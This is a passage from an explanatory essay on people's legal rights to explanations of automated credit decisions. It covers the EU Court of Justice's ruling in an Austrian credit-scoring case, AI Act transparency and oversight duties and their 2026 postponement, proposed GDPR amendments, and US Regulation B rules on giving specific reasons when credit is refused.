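CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy protected it from disclosing more. It had told CK little except that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 the court found that this was not enough. But the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done its duty, although it had given CK no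 further information. CK challenged the city's decision in another Austrian court.

The information she did get also appeared to be wrong. It included a score showing very good credit, but the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month.

The second Austrian court appointed an expert, who thought the agency should disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted CK to see a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. The court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires.

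### Procedure and principles

The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. It took these terms partly from the Czech and Polish versions of the GDPR, where the words for "logic" can be translated as "procedure" and "principles". Its main argument was that the purpose of an explanation is to let people use their right to contest automated decisions, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons.

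The Court did not adopt the expert's list. It held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. In the terms used earlier, disclosing the steps ends secrecy but not opacity. The Court added that an organisation must explain even a complicated system.

The lender's one-line formula might be simple enough to meet the legal requirement. But the applicant would learn more from a letter telling her that the lender counts debt twice in her postcode, and that she would otherwise have scored 1 and got the loan.

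The word "actually" rules out plausible but unfaithful explanations. The Court required the agency to explain why the real assessment differed from the result it had reported to CK. A justification that would fit any refusal, such as general default statistics, would not meet this standard either.

The judgment also allows the national court to find it sufficiently transparent to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, so our lender could choose one that suits it and tell the applicant only about her debts. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the lender used, so she would at least find out that it had used her postcode. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), she must also be able to understand how the lender used her data. On that reading, an explanation that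 mentions her postcode but not its effect on her debts is not enough.

### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a rule. An organisation that wants to keep information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person can see.

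This also provides a way to check faithfulness. CK could not tell whether the agency's account was true, and the Court did not give her the list of other people's scores that the expert wanted her to have. But an authority that has the formula can recalculate her score. In March 2025, less than two weeks after the ruling, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers to make its members aware of the duty.

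### What the AI Act requires

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's page *AI Act* includes credit scoring that can deny people a loan among its examples. The page also lists the difficulty of finding out why an AI system made a decision as a reason for the law.

Article 13 requires the developer to make a system transparent enough for the people who use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. They must also describe any features that help explain an output, but only "where applicable", so a developer whose system has no such features may have nothing to describe.

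Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the system enable its overseer to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, and stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much. The overseer must also be able to interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

"Interpret" could mean two things for the back-office employee. He might only need to know that a score of −1 means a refusal and that such scores are wrong half the time for indebted people in flagged postcodes. He can learn that from a test record. Or he might need to know that the flag lowered this score by two points. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools as an example of what to take into account, but doesn't require any particular tool or a causal explanation of a single output. I think developers are more likely to build for the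 first, weaker reading, because it costs less and the text allows it.

Article 86, reproduced in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, covers decisions that an organisation makes "on the basis of the output" of most kinds of high-risk system. A person affected by such a decision can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

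This right also covers decisions that a human makes with a system's help, so the applicant would keep it even if the employee often overruled the score. The right adds less for fully automated decisions, because Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already give the person the same right. Before the Act was adopted, AlgoSoc wrote in an opinion piece that the new right's added value was questionable if the GDPR already contains a right to explanation, but that it could still be useful.

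An explanation of the system's role would have to tell the applicant whether the employee had followed the score or reached his own view. Querying the model can't show her this. It is less clear whether the "main elements" of the decision include the effect of her postcode or only the fact that it was considered. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. If courts agree, they will probably demand as much as the Court of Justice did for CK.

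### What the 2026 amendments postponed

Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them along with most other duties for high-risk systems. They will apply to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring, from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. They will apply to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. The official reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

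In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo argues that legislators only gave themselves more time and did not solve the real problem, which is the excessive demands on high-risk systems.

The amendments leave Article 86 unchanged. It is in Chapter IX of the Act (European Commission, *Article 86*), while the postponed duties are in Chapter III. Article 86 therefore applies from the general starting date of 2 August 2026, which did not move (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026).

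But the right may have little effect before December 2027, because the postponed rules include those that determine which systems count as high-risk. The amended Article 111 also exempts organisations that use high-risk systems already on the market before the new date, unless the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exemption covers the whole Act, including Article 86. A lender that introduced its model in 2026 and did not significantly change its design could then refuse an Article 86 request for an explanation even after 2027. A court might read the exemption more narrowly, since the official reasons for it are mostly about giving developers time to comply.

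The same regulation weakened a duty that already affects overseers. The original Act required organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI know enough about it. Organisations must now take measures to support that knowledge, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The GDPR's provisions on automated decisions have not changed so far. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament were to follow (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* by GDPR-OMNIBUS, a site that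 rates members on privacy.

Two parts of the Commission's proposal could affect the applicant. One would make it easier for a company to argue that an automated decision is necessary for a contract, even if a person could have made it. The other would let organisations refuse data requests from people who misuse their right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. A lender might claim that an applicant who wants evidence for a lawsuit is misusing the right in this way.

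Workers have used such requests in this way. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that the proposal weakens the data rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers, for example, have relied on these rights. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ordered Uber to explain automated decisions to dismiss drivers, and found that the human involvement Uber pointed to was little more than symbolic.

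### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, an American lender that refuses someone credit must give them the specific principal reasons or tell them that they can ask for the reasons. This duty applies whether a person, a formula or a neural network made the decision, so the arguments in the SCHUFA case about human involvement would not arise.

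Under Regulation B, a lender can't give "You failed to achieve a qualifying score" as its reason for refusing credit. The official commentary requires the reasons to describe factors the lender actually scored and to include every principal one, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. This is a requirement of faithfulness, as in the Austrian case. But the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "postcode" would be an acceptable reason.

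The commentary suggests two ways of choosing the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. These can give different answers. The second lender described earlier uses the formula s = I − 1.5D − 1.5P − 0.5, which takes 3 points from the applicant for her debt and 1.5 for her postcode. Suppose the averages are as follows:

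| Compared with | Average points for debt | Average points for postcode | Her shortfall on debt | Her shortfall on postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who only just passed | −2.7 | −0.15 | 0.3 | 1.35 |
| All applicants | −1.5 | −0.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The first method gives her postcode as the main reason, while the second gives her debt. This is the problem of choosing a baseline for Shapley values, and the commentary leaves the choice to the lender. It is even harder to rank the reasons under the original lender's formula, because it multiplies debt by postcode and so has no separate points for each. The commentary also allows other methods, as long as they produce substantially similar results.

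The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the regulator responsible, addressed opaque models in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that a lender can't use a model's complexity as an excuse. It added that lenders who use separate software to explain a model must be able to check that the explanations are accurate, which may be impossible for some models. In 2023 it warned lenders not to pick the closest reason on the CFPB's sample form if the real reason isn't listed.

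Circulars are guidance, which the CFPB can withdraw without a new law. It withdrew 67 guidance documents in one day in May 2025. But the duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, not from any circular.

### Whether organisations comply

Checking that an organisation has appointed an overseer is easier than checking that the overseer is effective. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe this as a choice between checklists, which are simple but may not show whether oversight works, and experiments, which are expensive and must be repeated as the system or its setting changes.

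An inspector could test whether the employee can override the system when he should by slipping files with known errors into his normal work. If he corrects all 30 planted errors, the 3/n rule suggests that he misses fewer than about 10% of errors like these. To test whether he can interpret the system's output, the inspector could ask him to predict how a score would change if the flag were removed. He could do well on one test and badly on the other.

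Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies can make faulty systems look acceptable. He would require an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works before using the system. I think the agency should have to provide this evidence, since it claims that a human will catch the errors.

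In 2025 MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of experts whether effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability. Most (77%) disagreed, many because an overseer who gets no explanation may approve whatever the system recommends. Their view is opinion rather than evidence, and the experiments with supervisors described earlier give it only limited support.

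Under New York City's law on automated hiring tools, employers' duties depend on how much discretion people keep. Employers must publish a bias audit and notify candidates, but only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and they judge this for themselves. Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the rest broke the law, decided that it didn't apply to them, or didn't use such tools.

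### How far each rule reaches

These rules hardly go beyond a model's inputs to its internal computations or its training:

| Rule | What someone would learn about the refusal | Causal explanation required |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The applicant learns which data the lender used and how | Effects of inputs |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The applicant learns what part the score played in the employee's decision, and the decision's main elements | The system's role; effects of inputs unclear |
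| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | The employee learns enough to interpret the score and override it | None clearly required |
| US Regulation B | The applicant learns the main factors that counted against her | Names of inputs, without their effects |

The 2026 amendments let the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for some AI systems, order companies to give it access to those systems and explain them. But this is a power to investigate, and companies don't have to understand a model's internal computations before they use it.

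The GDPR could still be difficult to satisfy if the lender used a language model. The lender could rerun the applicant's file with and without the flag to find out how her postcode affected the result. This would not reveal the principles the model follows, because different rules can give the same results on the few files the lender tests. Lenders can comply using today's methods if it is enough to describe the effect of different data, as the Austrian court's option allows. If courts also require the principles, a lender that can't state them may have to use a simpler model.
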